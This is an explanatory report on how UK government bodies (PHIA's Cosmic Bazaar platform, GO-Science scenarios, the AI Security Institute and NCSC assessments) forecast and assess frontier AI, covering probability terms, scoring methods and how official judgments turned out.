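# How the UK government uses forecasting and foresight on frontier AI

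## What are Britain's forecasting and foresight channels, and how do they differ?

The British government uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Since 2020, several parts of the British state have tried to judge how such models will develop. Civil servants have used an internal website to estimate the percentage chance that events will happen by set dates. Intelligence analysts have written assessments using a fixed set of terms for likelihood, a science office has written scenarios set in 2030, and a testing institute has measured the models themselves and plotted the results. The civil service calls structured work on possible futures "foresight". A forecast is narrower, giving a numerical probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date.

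### The bodies and whom they report to

In 2004 Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction that had preceded the Iraq war. As part of its response, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment and the team around it, both known as PHIA, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023). The team sets standards for more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across government. It maintains the probability yardstick, a table that ties phrases such as "highly unlikely" to percentage ranges, and it ran Cosmic Bazaar, the forecasting website for civil servants. PHIA is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The organisation writes assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council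 and senior officials. Its head also chairs the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials agree those assessments, and is responsible to the Prime Minister in that role, according to *Adrian Bird CB*, the UK government's biography of the current chair.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) runs the government's foresight work and supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Professor Dame Angela McLean. Its *About us* page says it is operationally independent and is part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade for administrative purposes only. The Chief Scientific Adviser reports outside that department, to the Cabinet Secretary (the country's most senior civil servant) and the Prime Minister, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Older official guidance, *Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, names only the Cabinet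 Secretary.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had its own secretary of state, led on AI policy for most of the period, and officials wrote most of the AI documents of 2023 to 2026 for it. Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023 and Andy Burnham broke it up in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce joined the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as its head. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake, partly because one department had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services.

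The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and studies their risks. It began as a taskforce, set up in 2023 and unrelated to Ilott's, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change of name to January 2025, but the ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced it at the Munich Security Conference days after the Paris AI summit, which puts it in February. AISI has since moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office.

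The AI Security Institute has closer informal links to the Prime Minister than the organisation chart suggests. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute said at the time that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

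The National Cyber Security Centre advises the country on cyberattacks and publishes assessments of how AI will change them. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. The July 2026 reorganisation listed no change to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Cosmic Bazaar opens to civil servants |
| February 2023 | Sunak creates DSIT; Cosmic Bazaar and INFER, an American forecasting platform, announce that they will run identical questions, some of them on AI |
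| October 2023 | The government publishes a discussion paper on frontier AI, with GO-Science's paper on future risks as an annex |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founds the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| April 2025 | GO-Science's full report on its first AI scenarios for 2030 appears |
| June 2026 | GO-Science publishes a new set of scenarios for 2030 |

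Officials' judgments are sometimes published long after they are made. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) came out on 25 October, a week before the summit. GO-Science had drawn up its first scenarios that year, but the government did not publish the full report on them until 28 April 2025.

### Why the government wants a check on company timelines

GO-Science wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, an annex to the UK government's discussion paper, that staff at AI companies may be more certain than outsiders about the timing and abilities of their next generation of models. It consulted more than 50 experts for the annex between April and September 2023. Outsiders have little information about training data and few tools for evaluating models, and experts don't agree on how to measure progress.

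But GO-Science observed that many of the experts who predicted imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks) had a commercial interest in it. A company that seems to have a powerful model, with more powerful ones on the way, can more easily attract investment, as well as users whose data help to improve the model. GO-Science judged these incentives "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". On this view, a minister who hears an executive's timeline in private should not assume that it is franker than a public one.

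The companies' motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. GO-Science did not suggest how much officials should discount such claims. In June 2026, McLean wrote in the foreword to GO-Science's new scenarios that AI capabilities had advanced dramatically since 2023. An official who had dismissed all the industry's optimism as salesmanship would have been poorly prepared for that advance.

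Britain's channels have access to different information. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters could draw only on public information. They therefore could not see inside a company, but they had no product to promote, and the site ranked them by accuracy. AISI, which has tested frontier models since November 2023, can examine some of what outside forecasters have to guess at.

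Pressure also comes from the policymakers who use the analysis. PHIA's framework requires analysts to "resist pressure to portray the world as policy-makers might wish it to be", and the Iraq war showed the profession why this matters. GO-Science has operational independence to protect it. AISI's position has been more awkward since July 2026, because the Cabinet Office is now also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, and the neighbouring AI Taskforce is meant to unlock growth from it. Being close to the Prime Minister helps an institute get a hearing, but it may also make unwelcome findings harder to deliver, although nothing on the record shows that this has happened.

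### One question in four forms

Officials make four kinds of statement about the future of AI, and readers easily confuse them. One question that illustrates the differences is whether AI will be able, by the end of 2030, to automate most remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer.

A forecaster would have to rewrite the question before answering it, because "most remote work" has no agreed measure. A usable version might be "On 31 December 2030, will AI systems complete at least half of a fixed sample of paid remote jobs to a standard that the clients accept?" The forecast is then a probability, say 30 per cent (this figure and the one in the next example are invented). On a platform like Cosmic Bazaar, many people answer the same question and the organisers combine their answers, a method known as crowd forecasting. When the date arrives, the answer is yes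 or no, and anyone can calculate the error, usually as a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

A minister can use a forecast to work out how much is worth spending to prevent a loss. If an unprepared labour market would cost the country £10 billion, a 30 per cent chance of that justifies spending up to £3 billion on measures that would prevent the whole loss. The minister can't tell from the probability what those measures should be. The forecast also covers only a sample of jobs, which may not represent remote work as a whole well. GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" in 2023 because it can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise and can leave out factors such as regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. Written reasons partly make up for these limits, and INFER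 (2023) announced that forecasters on its own site and Cosmic Bazaar would provide them with their probabilities.

A single forecast of 30 per cent cannot be shown wrong, because events with that probability happen three times in ten. But if forecasters give a 30 per cent chance to each of a hundred events and sixty of them happen, their forecasts were much too low.

An intelligence analyst would answer the original question in words: "It is unlikely that AI will be able to automate most remote work by the end of 2030." On the yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, so the judgment is close to the invented forecast. But the analyst can also use secret material, says how much confidence the evidence supports, and explains what the judgment means for the decision at hand, which PHIA calls the "so what?". A minister with little time may find this more useful than a percentage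 alone.

Such a judgment can in principle be scored like a forecast, by taking a figure from within the range, but only if the analyst has specified an event and a date. Official writing often specifies neither. In 2023 GO-Science judged it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that their creators still had the necessary data, computing power, funding and skills. That was correct, but it is hard to think of anything that would have made it incorrect, because it included no measure of capability and no final date, and most failures could have been attributed to a shortage of one of those resources.

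The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has addressed the remote-work question in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out five scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures for testing policies. In "Augmented Growth", AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform by 2030. In "Transformation Economy", it can do so from 2029. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", skilled people remain better at open-ended work. GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of the work and built the scenarios to contrast with one another, so the fact that AI can do most remote work in three of the five does not imply a 60 per cent chance.

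The scenarios are useful to a minister because they can be compared. AI has much the same abilities in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in the first, law, social preference and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In the second, businesses remove people from most tasks, large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go overseas. A minister can test a retraining scheme against both scenarios without knowing which is coming, and a scheme that works only in the first is risky.

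A drawback of these scenarios is that no single one can be shown wrong, since GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five. The set as a whole is slightly easier to prove wrong, because 2030 could fall outside it. Even the lowest capability score in the scenarios assumes AI substantially more capable than that of 2026, so the whole set would be wrong if AI capabilities did not improve at all by 2030.

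The fourth form starts from measurements. The AI Security Institute's tests are the main British source of these, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends in them. For the remote-work question, the best-known series comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In the scenarios report, GO-Science cites a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, for software tasks at around 50 per cent success. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. If that trend continued, models would manage a task that takes a person a full working year by about the start of 2028.

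The trend implies that AI will automate most remote work by 2030 only under two further assumptions. The first is that the trend continues. This is easy to check, because every new model adds a data point and a departure from the trend would show within months. No other form gives a minister such quick feedback. But the same arithmetic carried to the end of 2030 gives tasks of nearly three thousand working years, a length at which the measure is meaningless. The second assumption is that success at software tasks carries over to remote work in general, which new data points on the trend do not test. GO-Science warned that the METR figures come from structured work with easily verified results, and do not directly measure messier cognitive work or how fast employers adopt AI.

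GO-Science nevertheless used the METR series as one of many sources for its higher-capability scenarios. The METR trend could have failed within months, but the scenarios describe 2030 and have no probabilities attached. A reader who wants to hold anyone accountable for the prediction therefore has to go back to the measurements.

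## How did Cosmic Bazaar work, and what did it ask about AI?

Cosmic Bazaar was the only British channel built to produce forecasts in the strict sense. PHIA opened it in April 2020, was still running it in late 2023, and did not publish the results. Outsiders know about the platform from press accounts, American researchers who admired it, and a joint project in 2023. That project is the source of the only question about AI that anyone can trace to Cosmic Bazaar.

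### American tournaments and British interest

PHIA borrowed the idea from the United States. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a tournament to find the best way to forecast the events that analysts write about. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, entered a team. He had already gathered more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, most of whom did only slightly better than chance, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an essay by a former intelligence officer. Tetlock called the few who did much better superforecasters. They revised their forecasts often and watched for their own biases.

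His team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It trained its members to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and put them into groups, which improved their accuracy. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, the most important factor was an algorithm that identified the best forecasters and gave their answers more weight. The algorithm also pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, because each forecaster is cautious when they have only part of the relevant information, but the group has much more of it. An average of 80 per cent became 95, and an average of 30 became 15.

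In the same year, IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and sells for 60 cents implies a 60 per cent chance. The analysts traded in points instead of money. PHIA chose the simpler design, a prediction poll, in which people type in a probability. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) also favoured polls, partly because a market can reward a well-timed trade more than an accurate forecast.

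Superforecasting had supporters close to Downing Street just before Cosmic Bazaar opened. In early 2020 Rachel Wolf, who had helped to write the Conservative manifesto for the December 2019 election, listed it among the things civil servants should learn. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a government unit, agreed with her. In 2019 it had asked 81 officials to estimate the probability of near-future events, many of them about whether government projects would succeed. Some officials were much more accurate than others, and seniority was no guide to accuracy. The five best included a senior Whitehall official and an HR co-ordinator at BIT. BIT had also surveyed more than 500 policymakers and found signs of overconfidence in over two thirds of them.

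BIT wanted forecasts that departments could use in planning, such as when an IT upgrade would work or how many staff a stretched team would lose. PHIA instead wanted to improve intelligence analysis. No published document shows that Wolf's article or BIT's test influenced PHIA. PHIA's forecasters considered whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, how far Arctic sea ice would shrink and how fast covid rates would fall.

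The American company Cultivate Labs supplied the software. Its chief executive, Adam Siegel, said the name Cosmic Bazaar came out of beers and dinner at an Indian restaurant, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*.

### From a question to a score

A question from 2023 illustrates the process. That spring, Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, Canada's privacy commissioner had opened an investigation, and regulators in several European countries were considering action. An official might have wondered whether other governments would follow Italy. Nobody could score a forecast on that question, because "follow" could mean anything from a warning letter to a ban.

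INFER's *Will a country ban or take regulatory actions that ultimately block access* (2023) therefore narrowed the question to whether any country would cut off access to OpenAI's models between 1 June and 31 October. The answer would be yes only if a country dropped off OpenAI's own list of supported countries because of a new law or regulatory action. A temporary ban, a ban on ChatGPT alone or a binding decision by the European Union would count, but a withdrawal that OpenAI chose for its own reasons would not. Such rules take more work to write than the question itself, but they prevent disputes about which forecasters were right.

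On Cosmic Bazaar, forecasters logged in and gave their probabilities anonymously, so a junior official could contradict a director without risk to either. They could revise their forecasts as news came in, comment on questions and "upvote" other people's comments. PHIA's programme also included seminars on the topics. On INFER, 184 people made 675 forecasts in five months, an average of between three and four each.

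PHIA has not published its formula for combining the answers, so it is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar gave extra weight to the best forecasters, as Tetlock's team did in the Good Judgment Project, or treated everyone equally. Much of the project's advantage came from the weighting, so its results are a weaker guide to Cosmic Bazaar's performance if the platform treated everyone equally.

When a question closed, the organisers could score everyone who had answered it. INFER does this with the Brier score, which takes the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), squares each gap and adds the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance, the crowd gives it 40 per cent, and it does not happen. The forecaster gave "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.8, when the right figures were 0 and 1. Both gaps are 0.2, so the forecaster's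 score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The crowd's gaps are both 0.4, so its score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The forecaster's relative score is 0.08 minus 0.32, or -0.24, and a negative relative score means that the forecaster beat the crowd.

If the event had happened, the forecaster would have scored 1.28 and the crowd 0.72, giving the forecaster a relative score of +0.56. By disagreeing with the crowd, the forecaster therefore risked losing 0.56 to gain 0.24. This was worthwhile only if the true chance of the event was below 30 per cent, halfway between the two forecasts.

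Forecasters also get better Brier scores, on average, by entering what they believe. A forecaster who believes 20 per cent but enters zero, to look decisive, can expect a worse average score (0.40) than one who enters the true belief (0.32). According to Arc Digital, confident forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar gained more than cautious ones when they were right and lost more when they were wrong, which fits this kind of rule.

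One forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER) received a relative score of 0.76 on the OpenAI question. Someone would get roughly that score by consistently forecasting a 62 per cent chance of a ban while the crowd's forecast stayed close to zero.

Forecasters have to answer many questions before a ranking shows much about their skill rather than their luck. On INFER's leaderboard for the questions it shared with PHIA, nobody in the top twenty had answered more than six, and seven of them, including the person in tenth place, had answered only one.

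The hardest part of the British process to follow is how forecasts reached the people who could use them. INFER sent American officials regular summaries of its crowd's forecasts, and in 2023 it began using AI to condense the forecasters' written reasons. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) has published no comparable report from Cosmic Bazaar. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts were also numerical, while PHIA's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* tells analysts to use the words of the probability yardstick because numbers can look too precise. An analyst who wanted to quote a forecast from the crowd would have had to convert it into those words or explain why they used a number.

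### How big was the crowd?

The Economist reported in April 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar in its first year. Ciocca and colleagues reported that the total was 19,000 by November 2021, so the monthly rate had risen by about half. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters.

Those headcounts include many people who tried the site and then stopped using it. In 2021 only about 200 people took part regularly each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. Ten thousand forecasts a year, spread over 35 questions, is about 24 per question per month, including revisions. That is respectable participation for a voluntary exercise whose only prize was a place in the rankings. But very few participants may have known a specialised subject such as AI well.

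### The questions shared with INFER

In February 2023, PHIA and INFER announced identical questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. The University of Maryland and Cultivate Labs ran INFER for the US government, and anyone could join its public site. The organisers wanted to see where officials and outsiders agreed or differed, and whether either group noticed a change first.

Only one question that INFER labelled as joint with PHIA is known to concern AI, the one about access to OpenAI's models. The final forecast from INFER's crowd was 2.72 per cent, and no country blocked access in the period.

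One joint question, INFER's *What percentage of the UK's consumption of transport fuels will come from* (2023), was about biofuels. The crowd gave a 98 per cent chance that their share would be at least 6 per cent, and the actual figure was 7.5 per cent. INFER's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) asked whether GPT-5 would be released that year, but it does not carry PHIA's name, so it should not be counted as a Cosmic Bazaar question.

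| Question | Labelled as joint with PHIA? | INFER crowd's final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any country block access to OpenAI's models, June to October 2023? | Yes | 2.72% | No |
| Will biofuels make up at least 6% of British transport fuel in 2023? | Yes | 98% | Yes (7.5%) |
| Will OpenAI release GPT-5 to the public in 2023? | No | 2% | No |

INFER's crowd was right each time, but the two AI questions were easy. Both asked whether something dramatic would happen within months, and anyone who always predicts no change will do well on questions like that. The biofuels forecast was a little more impressive. The question quoted shares of 5.7 per cent for 2020 and 4.9 per cent for 2021, so the crowd had to expect a break with the recent past, and within days of the question opening it rated the right answer most likely. But the government published the figures quarterly, so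 forecasters could see partial results before the final one.

Neither side has published the British crowd's probabilities. *Looking back* (2023), INFER's review of the year, says the organisers "gained comparative insight from the two communities" but gives no figures. *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials* (Frick, 2023) is more forthcoming about a different exercise, describing how crowd and expert forecasts informed a seminar on AI and disinformation. The lack of published detail about Cosmic Bazaar therefore probably reflects British caution more than American reluctance, although neither government has explained it.

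As a result, nobody outside government can tell whether British officials were better or worse than the public at forecasting AI. Even full results on the OpenAI question would have revealed little about frontier AI, because it was about what regulators would do. In 2023 British ministers most needed to know how capable the next models would be and when they would arrive. Cosmic Bazaar may have included questions about that, but none are public.

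The platform would have struggled with the longest-range questions in any case. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock found that forecasting accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and a question asked in 2023 about AI in 2030 is beyond that limit. A crowd can still help by forecasting intermediate steps, such as a test score or a company's spending by the end of next year. INFER has done this for other subjects, working with officials to break a large issue into smaller events that people can forecast. But someone must then judge what the steps imply for the larger question, which is the kind of work analysts do.

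### Do crowds forecast better than analysts?

Cosmic Bazaar's value to ministers depended on whether its forecasts were better than the written assessments they already received. PHIA has not published a test of this, and the closest evidence comes from the classified American prediction market.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports dated 2012 to 2014. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, the researchers recruited five experienced analysts, who had not written the reports, to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. The market's administrators posted the same questions, and the researchers compared each reader's estimate with the market's probability on the same day. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome,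 and those inferred from the reports were 0.416 away.

The traders had fresher news, because the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but this explains at most part of the gap. If it explained the whole result, the market's lead should have grown with the delay. Instead the lead shrank, from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest. The researchers also asked the readers to adjust the reports' implied forecasts for later events, and this cut the average error only to 0.394.

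In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, the Canadian defence scientist Mandel (2019) found a more serious problem. The five analysts had also made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's, with an average squared error of 0.194 against 0.188. (These scores count the squared error once, so they are half the size of INFER's.) The analysts' estimates of what the reports implied were much less accurate, at 0.252. Because five people working alone did about as well as the market, its lead over the reports may have had nothing to do with the wisdom of crowds.

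Mandel also doubted that the readers' estimates measured what the reports implied. The estimates tended to follow the readers' own opinions, with a correlation of 0.52, so some of the error that Stastny and Lehner attributed to the reports may have been the readers'. The traders also had the advantage of choosing which questions to answer, revising when they liked and getting regular feedback, while analysts mostly write on assigned subjects to a deadline.

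Mandel's criticism weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that the reports gave clear forecasts. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of the implied probability differed by at least 50 percentage points. If experienced analysts can disagree that much about what a report means, a minister can't get a dependable forecast from it, whatever its writers intended.

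Stastny and Lehner's breakdown implies that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering "no" to every question would have given an average error of about 0.18, far better than the market's. Nobody could have known beforehand that this would work so well, but both methods clearly overestimated how many events would happen. Of the events that the market gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance, only 27 per cent occurred.

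Advocates of crowd forecasting can also cite the Good Judgment Project, which beat the classified market by 25 to 30 per cent, according to Ciocca and colleagues. This compares one crowd with another, so it does not settle whether crowds beat analysts. But it suggests that a well-run crowd without secret information can outperform one that has it, which supports PHIA's decision to restrict its forecasters to public information. Without Cosmic Bazaar's scores, it is impossible to judge whether it was as well run.

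Mandel proposed a fairer trial, in which analysts working in their usual way and a crowd would answer the same questions from the start. PHIA was unusually well placed to hold one, since it set the analysts' standards and ran the crowd.

Crowd forecasts may be most useful alongside the analysts' reports. Stastny and Lehner found 37 cases in which a reader moved away from a report's own forecast after reading it, and in 32 of them the reader became more accurate. The readers had evidently learned something from the analysis even where its conclusion was wrong. A minister could reasonably take the probability from the crowd and the explanation from the analyst, and ask questions when the two conflict.

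### Why American researchers admired it, and how it ended

Ciocca and colleagues wrote their study at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that was campaigning for a new American forecasting platform. They presented Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. They thought it was strong because its forecasters were anonymous and came from dozens of departments, so were likely to think in different ways. They wrote that American programmes had mostly stalled. Some had advanced the science without a clear user in mind, and officials found the benefits harder to see than those of a new aircraft. Others never developed from research projects into permanent services.

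The classified market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Because IARPA's job was research, it needed another body to take the market over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, did so but then handed it back. Funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why their agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasting. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the threat to analysts who had built careers on their expertise. Fifty-six per cent said that decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent mentioned that the programmes were hard to use or the method was opaque.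 The interviewees all knew the programmes and may not have been typical, but their answers suggest that better software would not have saved the market.

PHIA avoided one of these problems. It was already responsible for standards of analysis across government, so Cosmic Bazaar had a permanent owner from the start. It is much less clear whether PHIA avoided the others. Ciocca and colleagues judged Cosmic Bazaar largely by how many people took part, and they gave no figures for its accuracy or for how often British analysts cited it. The American market had also attracted plenty of forecasters, and it ran for about ten years. There is no evidence that Cosmic Bazaar lasted as long.

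On 23 August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice inviting responses from suppliers of crowd forecasting software. It wanted an off-the-shelf product, managed by the supplier, that could combine numerical forecasts on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice did not name Cosmic Bazaar. It was preliminary market research, with a deadline of 22 September, and did not commit the department to buying anything. Still, it shows that officials wanted crowd forecasts more than four years after Cosmic Bazaar's launch. Officials also bought outside advice on AI. A contract notice from DSIT (2024) gives a value of £66,201 for work by Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, on "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks" between January and March 2024.

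Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, according to Ingber. The government has not announced when or why. The public record is equally consistent with a failure to find a supplier, a shortage of money and a lack of interest among readers. Ingber also reports that the forecasting work may restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. The institute could publish its questions and scores, as INFER does, which would let outsiders check how well a British crowd forecasts AI.

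## How do official assessments put probabilities on AI threats?

Forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar gave their probabilities as percentages, which the government did not publish. British intelligence analysts express theirs in words, and since 2023 the government has published several sets of these judgments about AI. Most include a date and a standard term for likelihood, so outsiders can check some of them against events.

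### The probability yardstick

The Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm developed a common scale for probability terms in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated version, according to Defence Intelligence (2023). The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) expects everyone in the profession to use it when writing all-source assessments, which draw on both secret and open information.

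| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95 to just under 100% |

Gaps of about five points separate the bands, so roughly 30 of the 100 points have no term. Defence Intelligence explained that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who puts the chance at 22 per cent must decide whether that is closer to "highly unlikely" or to "unlikely". Exactly even odds have no term either. "Realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds, though it sounds like an outside chance.

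The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) has not changed its probability terms or their ranges since 2023, so "likely" means the same in a 2026 assessment as in a 2023 one. The version of the scale published in March 2025 marks the figures as approximate and excludes 0, 50 and 100 per cent, but otherwise matches the one in the government's AI papers of October 2023. PHIA lists no later update.

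The lowest band, "remote chance", is too wide for catastrophic risks. The government's internal assessment of national security risks generally includes any emergency with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The band covers both that probability and 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times higher. A minister deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs to know which of the two the analyst means.

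### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts are also supposed to tell readers how confident they are in a probability, using PHIA's ratings of high, moderate or low. They choose a rating by considering the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is.

An analyst who thinks a hostile state probably won't steal a frontier model this year would call the theft "unlikely" whether the evidence was several good sources or a single old report. With only the old report, one new piece of intelligence could change the judgment to "likely". The analyst can warn the minister of this by giving the judgment a low confidence rating.

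The three full assessments of AI threats that the government published between 2023 and 2025 contain no confidence ratings. This is a serious omission, because AI changes fast and officials cannot see most of what companies and attackers are doing. All three warn of surprises in general terms, but readers can't tell from these warnings which judgments are the weakest.

### Words without the numbers

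PHIA says it used academic research to choose terms that fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but it cites no study. The need for a shared scale is better documented. The UK government's *Legal Risk Guidance* (2015) describes how, without one, some government lawyers gave percentages, some wrote of a "significant chance of winning" and some used traffic lights. The same words sometimes meant different things, and ministers did not always get an accurate picture of the risk.

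Experienced readers of intelligence have the same difficulty. In Stastny and Lehner's American study, analysts disagreed about what reports implied. Those reports did not use the British yardstick, so the study illustrates the problem PHIA faced but does not show how well PHIA has solved it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts the probability yardstick near the front of its AI assessments, but GO-Science put it after the 132 numbered paragraphs of its 2023 risk paper. Neither organisation gives the percentages beside the probability terms in the text, so readers who miss the yardstick won't see them. Including them would add only a few characters each time.

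### What did "highly unlikely" mean?

GO-Science wrote in the executive summary of its October 2023 paper that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". A note defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. In the body of the paper, GO-Science instead describes the experts' view as "very low likelihood", with "few plausible routes to being realised".

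"Highly unlikely" means a 10 to 20 per cent chance on the yardstick at the back of the paper. A minister who looked it up would conclude that many experts saw that much chance of human extinction or the collapse of society. Since these were the experts who played down the danger, the minister might reasonably assume that others put it higher. Preventing such a disaster would be among the most urgent tasks of any government if those figures were right.

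"Very low likelihood" is not a yardstick term, and in ordinary English it suggests a chance well below 10 per cent, perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A minister who read only that paragraph could decide to fund some research and concentrate on fraud and cyberattacks, which were already happening.

The second reading is probably closer to what the experts meant. GO-Science was summarising the views of people outside the intelligence profession, and nothing in the paper suggests that they had used the yardstick. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 5 would also be unlikely to say that there were few plausible routes to it. But the paper's own table supports the first reading, so ministers who consulted it were more likely to be misled.

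On either reading, it is also unclear whether "this" refers to AI becoming capable of destroying humanity or to AI actually doing so, which is less probable. GO-Science gave no timeframe either. PHIA (2025) tells analysts that a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, and that they should explain any likelihood terms from outside the yardstick. PHIA wrote these standards for intelligence analysts, not GO-Science, but they cover the information the minister was missing.

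The missing time period matters for planning. If the experts had the next 50 years in mind and the risk was the same every year, a total of 10 to 20 per cent would mean an annual chance of about 1 in 475 to 1 in 225. A total of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1 in 50,000 a year, still twice the minimum likelihood for including an emergency in the government's national assessment. In reality, the risk from models that did not yet exist would have fallen mostly in later years, but even the lower figure was not a reason to ignore the subject.

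### The main judgments and their results

The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* alongside GO-Science's paper. Generative AI creates new content, such as text or images. Annex B drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The NCSC then published assessments of AI and cyberattacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026.

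| Date | Judgment | Term | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI development will slow down | Unlikely | To 2025 | It did not |
| October 2023 | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | By 2025 | They did not |
| October 2023 | Generative AI will fully automate hacking | Unlikely | By 2025 | No sign that it did |
| October 2023 | Less-skilled attackers will carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certain | To 2025 | Unclear |
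| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain | Two years | Probably right, but the best evidence came later |
| January 2024 | AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | Likely | Two years | Hard to test |
| May 2025 | AI hacking tools will spread to more states and groups | Highly likely | To 2027 | Already happening |
| May 2025 | AI will mostly improve existing methods of attack | Highly likely | To 2027 | Right so far |
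| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use AI automation to work at scale and avoid detection | Highly likely | By 2027 | Scale yes, little sign of stealth |
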